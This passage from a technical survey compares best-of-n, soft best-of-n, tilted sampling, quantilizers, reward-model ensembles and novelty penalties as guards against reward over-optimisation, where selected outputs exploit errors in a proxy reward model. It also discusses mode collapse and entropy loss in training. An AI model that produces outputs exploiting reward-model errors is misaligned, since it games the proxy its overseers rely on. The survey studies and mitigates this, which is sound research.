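Even for win rate, best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers and picking one at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of them. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, the answer is picked from the top 100. Drawing more answers gives a more accurate estimate of the top tenth but does not make the selection stronger. The shortfall in win rate is at most about E(M) + M × e + 1/n, and only the last term depends on n.

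This method uses ranks, like best-of-n, but has a fixed target, like QAlign. Sriraman and Block also prove that the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than theirs when win rate is the goal. A developer still has to choose M, though. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when performance doesn't need to hold up for every n.

The table compares the methods on the original three-class example. The last column shows the effect of making the setting ten times greedier, by multiplying n or M by 10 or dividing β by 10.

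| Method | Best setting | True reward | True reward when ten times greedier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 10 | 1.995 | 1.950 |
| Pessimistic method | β = 0.2 | 1.985 | 1.895 |
| Best-of-n | n = 57 | 1.967 | 1.723 |
| Tilted distribution | β = 0.87 | 0.850 | −3.000 |

The top-fraction method does best because it treats all answers in the top tenth equally, so good answers and exploits keep their original ratio of about 1,000 to 1. Best-of-n must draw dozens of answers to be nearly certain of including a good one, and each draw raises the risk of including an exploit.

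The example somewhat favours the top-fraction method, because good answers make up exactly a tenth of the total, which matches M = 10. The last column is only a rough comparison, since a factor of ten means something different for each method. Still, two of the three methods that do well use random selection, so randomness doesn't explain why tilting fails here. The most important factor is how much a very high score can raise an answer's probability.

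### Evidence from image generation

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, use sequential Monte Carlo to sample from the tilted distribution over images. They argue that training an image model on the reward often leads to over-optimisation, while approximate methods of steering generation, which use less compute, don't raise the reward enough.

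At each step, the method scores a prediction of each finished image and uses the gradient of the score to push the next step towards a higher reward. It then weights the images to correct for that push. Predictions from very noisy images are unreliable, so the method gradually increases the reward's strength from zero to full. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes this as a way to reduce the resulting bias.

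According to *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), averages over the weighted images converge to those of the tilted distribution as the number of images grows. QAlign has the same kind of guarantee, and both are limited by the quality of the target distribution.

In this literature, "over-optimisation" also covers more than a fall in true reward. Kim and colleagues list low diversity as one of its signs in their slides. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in trained image models partly to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs, and partly to unreliable gradients from the reward model. Sampling from a fixed target could well help with the first problem, because the tilted distribution keeps every image the original model can produce,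 but a varied set of images can still consist largely of ones that exploit the reward model's errors.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) is more sceptical about sampling, arguing that sampling from the tilted distribution and searching for its highest point share a weakness. Both work directly on pixels or a compressed version of them, and these spaces are so large that either method can raise the score through patterns of noise unrelated to what the picture shows. The paper proposes adjusting the model's representation of an empty text prompt instead, so that changes are more likely to affect the content of the image. The argument serves partly to motivate this proposal, so it is not independent evidence of how often sampling fails. It does identify a way to limit exploits under either sampling or greedy search, which is to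 restrict the kinds of change the method can make.

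## Choosing how strongly to select

How strongly a method selects can matter more than which method a developer uses. In the three-class example, best-of-n has an average true reward of 1.97 with 57 draws and −1.16 with 10,000. Aouad and colleagues' KL budget, which grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, is a rough guide to where further selection stops being useful, but it doesn't locate the peak for a particular reward model. The peak can come early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with 25% label noise in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 draws.

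### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a temperature, β, to best-of-n. The method draws n answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward / β). This is the same as choosing one answer by importance weighting. As β approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a random draw from the reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* classifies both best-of-n and soft best-of-n as approximations to tilting an untempered reference model.

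Suppose five answers to a prompt have proxy rewards of 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the method picks each one. The second-to-last column gives the average true reward if every proxy reward is correct. The last column gives the average if the top answer is really worth 0 and the other proxy rewards are correct.

| β | Scores 3 | Scores 2.5 | Scores 2 | Scores 1 | Scores 0 | All scores correct | Top answer worth 0 |
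|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.92 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 46.3% | 28.1% | 17.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 2.49 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 33.6% | 26.2% | 20.4% | 12.4% | 7.5% | 2.19 | 1.19 |
| very large | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.70 | 1.10 |

In this example, softening the selection to β = 1 loses half a point if the scores are correct and gains 1.1 points if the top answer is an exploit. The gain comes from choosing the top answer less often, whether or not it is an exploit, so even the best β gets less than half of the 2.5 points available from the second answer.

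For a fixed β, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. Let w again be the tilting weight, exp(r/β)/Z. Verdun and colleagues' argument shows that an answer's tilted probability is at most 1 + (w − 1)/n times its probability under soft best-of-n. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the tilted distribution gives:

KL(tilted ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + Var(w)/n)

The variance is taken over the reference model's answers. For large n the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Verdun and colleagues prove that no faster rate is possible in general.

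The number of draws needed rises steeply as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes about 27 draws at β = 1, 1,300 at β = 0.25 and 550,000 at β = 0.1. A small β makes the target very greedy, so it puts most of its weight on rare answers, which a few draws will probably miss.

As with Metropolis-Hastings, slow convergence helps soft best-of-n when the target has low true reward. In the three-class example with β = 0.5, soft best-of-n with 100 draws averages a true reward of about 1.65, while its target averages −1.67.

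### Softening or drawing fewer answers

Softening the selection helps when expected true reward drops among the answers that the reward model scores highest. If true reward keeps rising all the way up the ranking, softening only lowers the expected true reward of the selected answer.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a simple example of such a fall. They describe each answer by its proxy percentile u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. True reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises slowly, peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average for best-of-n has a closed form:

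average true reward ≈ 34 × n / ((n + 12) × (n + 13))

Best-of-12 averages 0.68, compared with 0.19 for a single draw and 0.27 for best-of-100. Softening best-of-100 with the best possible β raises its average to about 0.67. Lowering n to 12 works just as well and uses about an eighth of the draws.

In the three-class example, lowering n beats softening by a much wider margin. With 10,000 draws, the best β (about 0.86) raises the average true reward from −1.16 to 0.86, whereas 57 draws without softening give 1.97. With 1,000 draws, softening doesn't help. The exploits score so far above everything else that any β large enough to restrain them also stops the method from distinguishing good answers from ordinary ones.

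There are still reasons to prefer softening. β can take any value, while n must be a whole number, and going from one draw to two already raises the average percentile from 50 to 67. Soft selection also doesn't treat a tiny difference in score as decisive. And a developer may already have drawn many answers for another purpose, such as a majority vote.

### At most one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem showing that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This makes tuning easier than it would be if true reward could rise and fall repeatedly.

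The theorem requires that true reward is bounded and that a stronger setting always shifts probability towards higher proxy rewards, meaning that the ratio of new to old probability increases with the proxy reward. Best-of-n and tilted distributions both meet the second requirement. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n with a fixed number of draws.

As stated, however, the theorem is false. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward for best-of-n is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25 and rises again to 0.95 at n = 300, so it changes direction twice. The published proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the setting.

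The conclusion does hold under a stronger condition, that true reward rises up to some percentile p and falls after it. For best-of-n there is a short proof. The selected answer lies below percentile u with probability uⁿ. Integrating by parts, the rate at which the average true reward changes with n is the integral over u of:

slope of true reward at u × (−ln u) × uⁿ

Dividing the total by pⁿ doesn't change its sign, and it turns uⁿ into (u/p)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks where u < p and the slope is positive, and grows where u > p and the slope is negative. The divided total therefore keeps falling, so once it is negative it stays negative.

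The three-class example meets this condition because ordinary answers score lowest, good answers score higher and exploitative answers score highest, but real reward models may not meet it. If one kind of exploit scores moderately well and the best answers score higher still, true reward could fall and then recover as selection gets stronger, and a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better one.

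### Finding the peak

HedgeTune, the calibration method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u.
3. Write the rate of change of the average true reward as a function of the setting, and solve numerically for the point where it is zero.

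For best-of-n, the average true reward is the integral of true reward × n × uⁿ⁻¹. Differentiating with respect to n gives the condition that the integral of

true reward × (1 + n × ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹

must equal zero. The developer solves this as though n could be a fraction and then rounds. For soft best-of-n, the peak is where the selected answer's true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance, averaged over possible sets of n candidates. The calculation needs no access to the language model's probabilities.

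The calibration needs true rewards at least once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Any errors in these rewards carry over into the calibration, including errors the proxy shares.

The labels also have to cover the top of the ranking. In the three-class example, a random set of 1,000 labelled answers usually contains no exploit. True reward then appears to keep rising with the proxy score, and calibrating on these labels leads to choosing as many draws as possible. Because proxy scores are easier to obtain than true rewards, it would make sense to score many answers and label mainly the highest. Among 100,000 answers, there would be about ten exploits, all within the 30 highest scorers.

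In the first of two tests of their methods, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They took a reward model's scores as the true reward and created a faulty proxy by reversing the scores at the top. They then measured how often the selected summary's true reward exceeded that of a random summary by at least 10%. Even when they reversed only the top 5% of scores, soft best-of-n with the best β improved this measure by about 10% over best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. Because the comparison used the same n for both methods, it shows that tuning β helps at a given n, but not that softening works better than reducing n.

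In the second, more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, some with 25% label noise. They applied these models to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning either n or β reached the peak. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those the best setting was no selection. The researchers add that a developer who has only preference data can find a good setting by trial and error.

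### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β, and needs many draws to approximate a greedy target. Khalaf and colleagues offer best-of-Poisson, an alternative with one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The randomness makes the output almost exactly a tilted distribution. The selected answer lies below percentile u only if every draw does. The guaranteed draw does so with probability u, and all the extra draws do so with probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying these and differentiating gives the density of the selected percentile:

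(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u))

Apart from the factor in brackets, this is an exponential in u, like the tilted distribution for a reward equal to u. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats more than the optimum. Best-of-Poisson needs about 10 draws on average to match β = 0.1, whereas soft best-of-n needs about 400 to bring its bound down to 0.01 nats.

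However, Best-of-Poisson depends only on ranks, so it approximates a distribution tilted by percentile, not by the original scores. In the three-class example, Best-of-Poisson's average true reward peaks at about 1.97, almost the same as for best-of-n, while tilting by the original scores reaches only 0.85.

### Soft selection in robots

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection on their simulated robots, using 75 candidate movements and three kinds of faulty simulator. They scaled β by σ, the typical spread of scores among candidates for the same decision. The unsteered control model, which carries out its first proposal, completed 43.8% of episodes safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3%.

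| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75: safe completion / violations | Soft selection: safe completion / violations | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% | σ/16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% | σ/8 |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% | σ/2 |

For the two errors in the arm's response, moderate softening did 8 to 9 points better than the unsteered model. Best-of-75 alone was 4 to 5 points ahead, which accounts for about half of that gain. Very soft selection, with β = 2σ, lost most of the gain. No setting helped much with misplaced objects. No single β was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of error. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation.

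The table shows favourable values of β, chosen after the results were known. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so a 4.3-point difference between two of them is only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. The evidence for an advantage over the unsteered model is much stronger than the evidence for an advantage over best-of-75.

Oddly, soft selection with a faulty simulator also did better than best-of-75 with an accurate one, which completed 49.8% of episodes safely. This may be chance, or the scoring rule, which looks only five control steps ahead, may be an imperfect proxy even with accurate physics.

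### Quantilizers

The methods so far aim for the highest average true reward. Another approach is to limit how much harm selection can add, even when we don't know where the reward model is wrong. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces such a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. She starts from the premise that an agent that maximises an incomplete objective may find unintended solutions. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might do so even if it caused a crash.

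A quantilizer ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the reference probabilities. Sriraman and Block's top-fraction method approximates this with q = 1/M and a finite number of draws.

The guarantee follows from one fact, which is that a quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let harm(y) be any cost that is never negative. Then:

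expected harm = Σ new(y) × harm(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ ref(y) × harm(y)

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference model. This limit holds for every possible measure of harm, so nobody has to define the harm in advance. No method within this limit of 1/q has a higher average proxy reward, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows.

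Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with a factor of n, since it makes any output at most n times as likely as before. A quantilizer gets more selection for the same factor. Its outputs, drawn from the top fraction q, have an average percentile of 1 − q/2, while best-of-n outputs average 1 − 1/(n + 1). These are equal when q = 2/(n + 1), and the quantilizer's factor, 1/q, is then (n + 1)/2, about half of n.

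For tilting, the factor is the largest value of exp(r/β)/Z. Because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, Z is at least exp(average r/β), and so:

factor ≤ exp((highest r − average r) / β)

This gives no guarantee if proxy rewards have no upper limit. At the best settings for the three-class example, the limits are 10 for the top-tenth method, 57 for best-of-n and 785 for tilting, whose true factor is 496. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method limits the average squared factor instead of the largest factor.

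#### What the guarantee assumes

A quantilizer's safety depends on both its reference model and q. If the reference model causes £1 billion of damage once in a million outputs, its expected harm is already £1,000 per output, and quantilizing with q = 0.01 could raise that to as much as £100,000. If an exploit's reference probability exceeds q, it can fill the entire top fraction. In the three-class example, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 would select only exploits.

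The guarantee also applies only to selecting one complete output. If a system quantilizes each of k successive steps, the factors multiply and the limit becomes (1/q)ᵏ. Even q = 0.5 gives a limit of about 10³⁰ over 100 steps. This affects methods that select in small pieces, such as reward-augmented decoding, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes as using the reward model to adjust the choice of every token. Selecting in small pieces is attractive because it can be more efficient. Verdun and colleagues argue that when rewards add up along a sequence, choosing among whole sequences becomes inefficient as the sequences get longer.

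Finally, the sum above assumes that the harm from an output doesn't depend on how often the system produces it. One large sale of shares may be harmless, but thousands of copies of an agent selecting the same sale could crash the market, and the sum would leave out that harm.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to agents that observe a false reward in some states of their environment. Suppose an agent chooses at random among 100 states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most five of them are corrupt, with a true reward of zero. Its average true reward is then at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An agent that maximises observed reward may choose a corrupt state and get no true reward. According to the paper, randomising can sacrifice a lot of observed reward, and in many environments an agent must travel between several rewarding states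 instead of staying in one.

### Averaging several reward models

None of these methods makes the reward model's ranking more accurate. An ensemble is meant to improve the ranking by scoring each answer with several reward models and combining the scores. If the models make different mistakes, averaging cancels some of them.

The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each of k models has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is:

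ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Adding reward models shrinks only the second term. If true rewards and errors each have a variance of 1, and different models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then under the Gaussian model best-of-1,000 has an average true reward of 2.29 with one reward model and 2.56 with five. No number of reward models can raise it above 2.65. If the errors were independent, five reward models would reach 2.96.

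The method of combining scores also matters. Suppose one of five models gives an exploit 6 points and the others give it 0. Its average of 1.2 ranks it below a good answer with a score of 2. If two models give it 6 points, its average rises to 2.4 and it ranks above the good answer. Taking the lowest of the five scores would reject the exploit in both cases, but would also reject good answers that even one model underrates. If all five models give the exploit 6 points, no method of combining the scores helps.

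In an early study, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles of reward models help mitigate over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in ranking finished answers. Optimising against one reward model often failed to improve the score from another trained on the same data, which suggests that many errors are specific to one model. Ensembles did better than single models, and they worked best when their members had been pretrained separately, not just trained separately on comparisons at the end. But some exploits survived because every member made similar errors.

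That is what one would expect if the members learned from the same comparisons, and so from the same labelers' mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with language models as judges. Training a model against an ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward curve than training against one, but in both cases accuracy on GSM8K first improved and then fell while the reward kept rising. The trained model seems to have found answers that several judges overrated at once.

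Disagreement between models can't reveal a shared error either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates error specific to each judge, which produces disagreement and tends to cancel out, from error common to all judges, which doesn't cancel or produce disagreement. Shared errors are dangerous when they vary from answer to answer. If every judge overrates all answers to a prompt by the same amount, the error is harmless because the ranking doesn't change.

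Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use disagreement between human raters to choose more cautiously. For a caution setting b, they replace an answer's average rating with:

−(1/b) × ln(average of exp(−b × rating))

The method gives low ratings extra weight. With b = 1, an answer rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 has a value of 2.33, although its average is 4. An answer rated 4, 4, 4 and 3 has a lower average, 3.75, but a higher value, 3.64, so the method ranks it higher. When several ratings per answer aren't available, Zou and colleagues measure how much a reward model's score varies under small perturbations. They don't claim that their guarantees for human ratings carry over fully to this substitute. The method also doesn't penalise a wrong answer that persuades every rater.

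### Penalising unusual answers

Regularised best-of-n subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score and keeps the highest result. Ichihara and colleagues study two versions. One uses the KL divergence between always giving answer y and the reference model, which is ln(1/ref(y)). The rule then picks the candidate with the highest value of:

proxy reward + β × ln ref(y)

This is the candidate with the highest probability under the tilted distribution. Long texts generally have lower probabilities than short ones, so the penalty also tends to favour short answers.

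The other version, based on the Wasserstein distance, penalises a candidate for being unlike the rest. It represents each candidate as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtracts β times the average distance to the other candidates. This lowers the score of an exploit that resembles nothing else in the batch, but not of one that the reference model frequently produces. Ichihara and colleagues also propose a simpler penalty based on sentence length, which did at least as well as the earlier versions in their experiments.

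They explain the benefit of the KL penalty as protection against a worst case, using a variant that chooses at random. The tilted distribution maximises the lowest average reward that an adversary could leave after altering the scores, provided the alterations satisfy:

Σ ref(y) × exp(alteration(y) / β) ≤ 1

The guarantee therefore covers a group of answers with total reference probability p only if the reward model overrates them by at most β × ln(1/p). For the exploits in the three-class example at β = 0.5, this limit is 4.6 points. The reward model overrates them by 9, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

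*From Curiosity to Caution* penalises answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction error should be low for similar answers and high for unusual ones, so the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward. Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning add the same error to the reward to encourage exploration.

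The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters, the OASST reward model and up to n = 512 draws. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
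| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. These results reflect how poor this reward model was as much as how good the penalty is. They also resemble the success of plain voting, which favours typical answers without using a reward model.

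When the small network learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's features, the best accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9%.

Because the penalty relies on the reward model's own features, it can also miss the reward model's errors. If the reward model represents a fluent wrong answer in the same way as a correct one, the small network will predict those features well and the wrong answer will get no penalty. The penalty will also lower the score of an excellent but unusual answer.

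In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues directly measured errors that no such correction can fix. They filtered out every movement the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe. With misplaced objects, the number of decisions in which the chosen movement was still unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because the search found more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

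They also tried adjusting the relative weights of safety and progress in the score, using data from the accurate simulator. In one group of tasks, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. But for an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, safe completion over all the held-out tasks fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. When objects were misplaced in the simulator, the fitted weight on safety was zero, so the simulator's safety predictions had no effect on the score. Catching unsafe movements in that case would require information that the faulty simulator doesn't have, such as a better estimate of where the objects are.

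## Temperature and the diversity of answers

Stronger selection raises the scores of a system's outputs but also makes them more alike. That is a drawback for anyone who wants ten ideas for a story or a range of candidate drugs. This similarity also affects search methods such as best-of-n and majority voting, which need a varied pool of candidates.

### Measuring diversity

Entropy, −Σ p(y) × ln p(y), is the most common measure of diversity. It is zero if a model always gives the same answer and ln m if the model is equally likely to give each of m answers. A simpler measure is the number of distinct answers in a fixed number of draws. Neither measures quality, so researchers also measure coverage, usually as pass@k, the chance that k draws include at least one correct answer. If each draw is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

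Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a prime number between 24 and 36. The correct answers are 29 and 31. The reference model outputs 29 with probability 50%, 31 with probability 10%, and 27, which is wrong, with probability 40%. The reward model gives 1 point for either correct answer and 0 for 27.

With β = 0.5, the unscaled weights are 0.5 × e² = 3.69 for 29, 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for 31 and 0.4 for 27. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 76.4%, 15.3% and 8.3%, and the entropy is 0.205 + 0.287 + 0.206 = 0.70 nats. The table compares this with other settings. The rows for T are calculated without a reward, with each number as a single token.

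| Setting | 29 | 31 | 27 (wrong) | Entropy (nats) | Distinct answers in 10 draws | Chance that 10 draws include 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 0.94 | 2.6 | 65% |
| β = 0.5 | 76.4% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.70 | 2.4 | 81% |
| β = 0.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 84% |
| T = 2 | 42.7% | 19.1% | 38.2% | 1.05 | 2.9 | 88% |
| T = 0.5 | 59.5% | 2.4% | 38.1% | 0.77 | 2.2 | 21% |

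Lowering either temperature reduces entropy, but the effects on coverage are opposite. Lowering β removes the wrong answer and makes 31 easier to find, while lowering T nearly removes 31 and leaves the wrong answer about as common as before. Whether a fall in entropy is good or bad therefore depends on which answers have disappeared.

The two correct answers have the same reward, so 29 stays five times as common as 31 at every β. As β falls, the entropy settles at 0.45 nats, whereas an even split would give 0.69.

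Even a small difference in proxy reward changes this. If the reward model gives 31 a score of 1.1 instead of 1, the odds of 31 against 29 are 0.2 × exp(0.1/β). The share of 31 among the correct answers is then 35% at β = 0.1, 60% at β = 0.05 and 97% at β = 0.02. The two are equally common only at β = 0.1 / ln 5, or about 0.062. A difference of 0.1 is well within the noise of most reward models, so at low β, chance can determine which correct answer dominates.

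### Mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of likely outputs, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual training objective causes it even if the optimisation is perfect. They apply the ratio formula above to two common situations. In the first, rewards differ and β is small, so the top-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability. With β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 points multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. In the second, all correct answers have equal rewards, as in most mathematics training, and the rare ones stay rare relative to the common ones whatever the value of β.

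The formula is correct, and its prediction held in a small simulation. The simulation had two modes with rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better one was rarer in the reference model. The formula puts the switch in preference at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The word "collapse" fits the first situation better than the second. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A five-to-one split fails that standard, but the reference model already had the same split. When rewards are equal, the ideal solution preserves the variety that the reference model had among correct answers.

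In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Without their correction, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s should not change, so the objective can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Unless the original model hardly ever wrote 2, the training process must also have added to the imbalance in the runs that settled on 1.

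#### How training narrows outputs

Part of the explanation is that gradient training favours answers that are already common. In the simplest version, each answer has its own logit, which rises at a rate of

p × (reward − average reward)

The average reward in the prime example starts at 0.6, so the logit of 29 rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and that of 31 at 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If training follows this rule without a KL penalty until wrong answers fall to 1%, the ratio of 29's probability to 31's grows from 5 to about 33. The chance of seeing 31 in ten draws drops from 65% to 26%, although the reward model scores both answers equally. Real training also uses small random batches, so an answer that happens to be over-represented early on can gain a lasting advantage in probability.

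A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio. But its pull is proportional to β, so with a small β the run may end long before that happens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have.

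*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the very weak sense that every answer keeps some probability above zero. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ would satisfy this condition.

Researchers also disagree about which direction of KL divergence to use. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes concentration on one mode to reverse KL, the divergence of the new model from its target, and recommends forward KL, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a flexible model can match its target under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. They also show that equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio even when forward KL is used as the penalty towards the reference model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* uses forward KL differently, measuring it from a new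 target built from the rewards of a group of sampled answers rather than from the reference model.

#### Rewarding rare answers more

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, MARA, changes the rewards. It picks the most common answer above a quality threshold as an anchor, and gives every other answer above the threshold a reward of:

anchor's reward + β × ln(anchor's reference probability / answer's reference probability)

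In the prime example with β = 0.1, the reward for 31 becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 5 = 1.16. The increase exactly cancels 31's lower reference probability, so the target becomes an even split.

In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced a nearly even mixture without losing accuracy. The results on open-ended chat are less clear. The table shows scores from a second reward model not used in training, and the average number of functionally distinct answers. RLOO is the algorithm that MARA modifies.

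| Method | Score from second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is noticeably more diverse than RLOO. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly reduced the count here, and the variety of word sequences rose. But diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, and MARA didn't restore it.

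The number of distinct outputs can rise while their range narrows. In a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59.

MARA also weakens the protection that comes from exploits being rare. In the three-class example, an exploit is a thousand times rarer than a good answer. If each class is a single answer and the threshold is 2 points, MARA's target gives the exploit and the good answer equal probability, for an average true reward of about −0.5. A greedy tilted distribution does worse, with an average approaching −3. Choosing at random among the top tenth keeps exploits rare and does much better, averaging 1.995. MARA raises the probability of every rare answer that scores above the threshold, which is safe only if the reward model scores those answers correctly.

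### Entropy loss in practice

For long outputs, researchers usually report the average entropy of the model's choice of next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, records that this average fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective number of options per token, which fell from 1.21 to 1.07.

These small entropies add up over a long text. If they are in nats, 1,000 tokens at 0.070 each total 70 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 10³⁰ texts. A model with such low token entropy may therefore reach the same conclusion every time even though it rarely writes the same text twice, which makes token entropy a poor substitute for counting distinct answers.

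Some loss of entropy comes with learning. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs:

performance = b − a × exp(entropy)

Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula limits performance to at most b − a. If it applied to the search agent, the fall in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the possible improvement. But the formula describes a correlation, so it doesn't show that keeping entropy high would raise the limit.

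The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It compares two strengths, 0.001 and 0.005, of an entropy bonus added to the training objective. The stronger bonus prevented more of the entropy loss and led to better test results. The comparison used two preliminary runs, but in the report's later experiments, an early collapse in entropy also generally went with worse performance.

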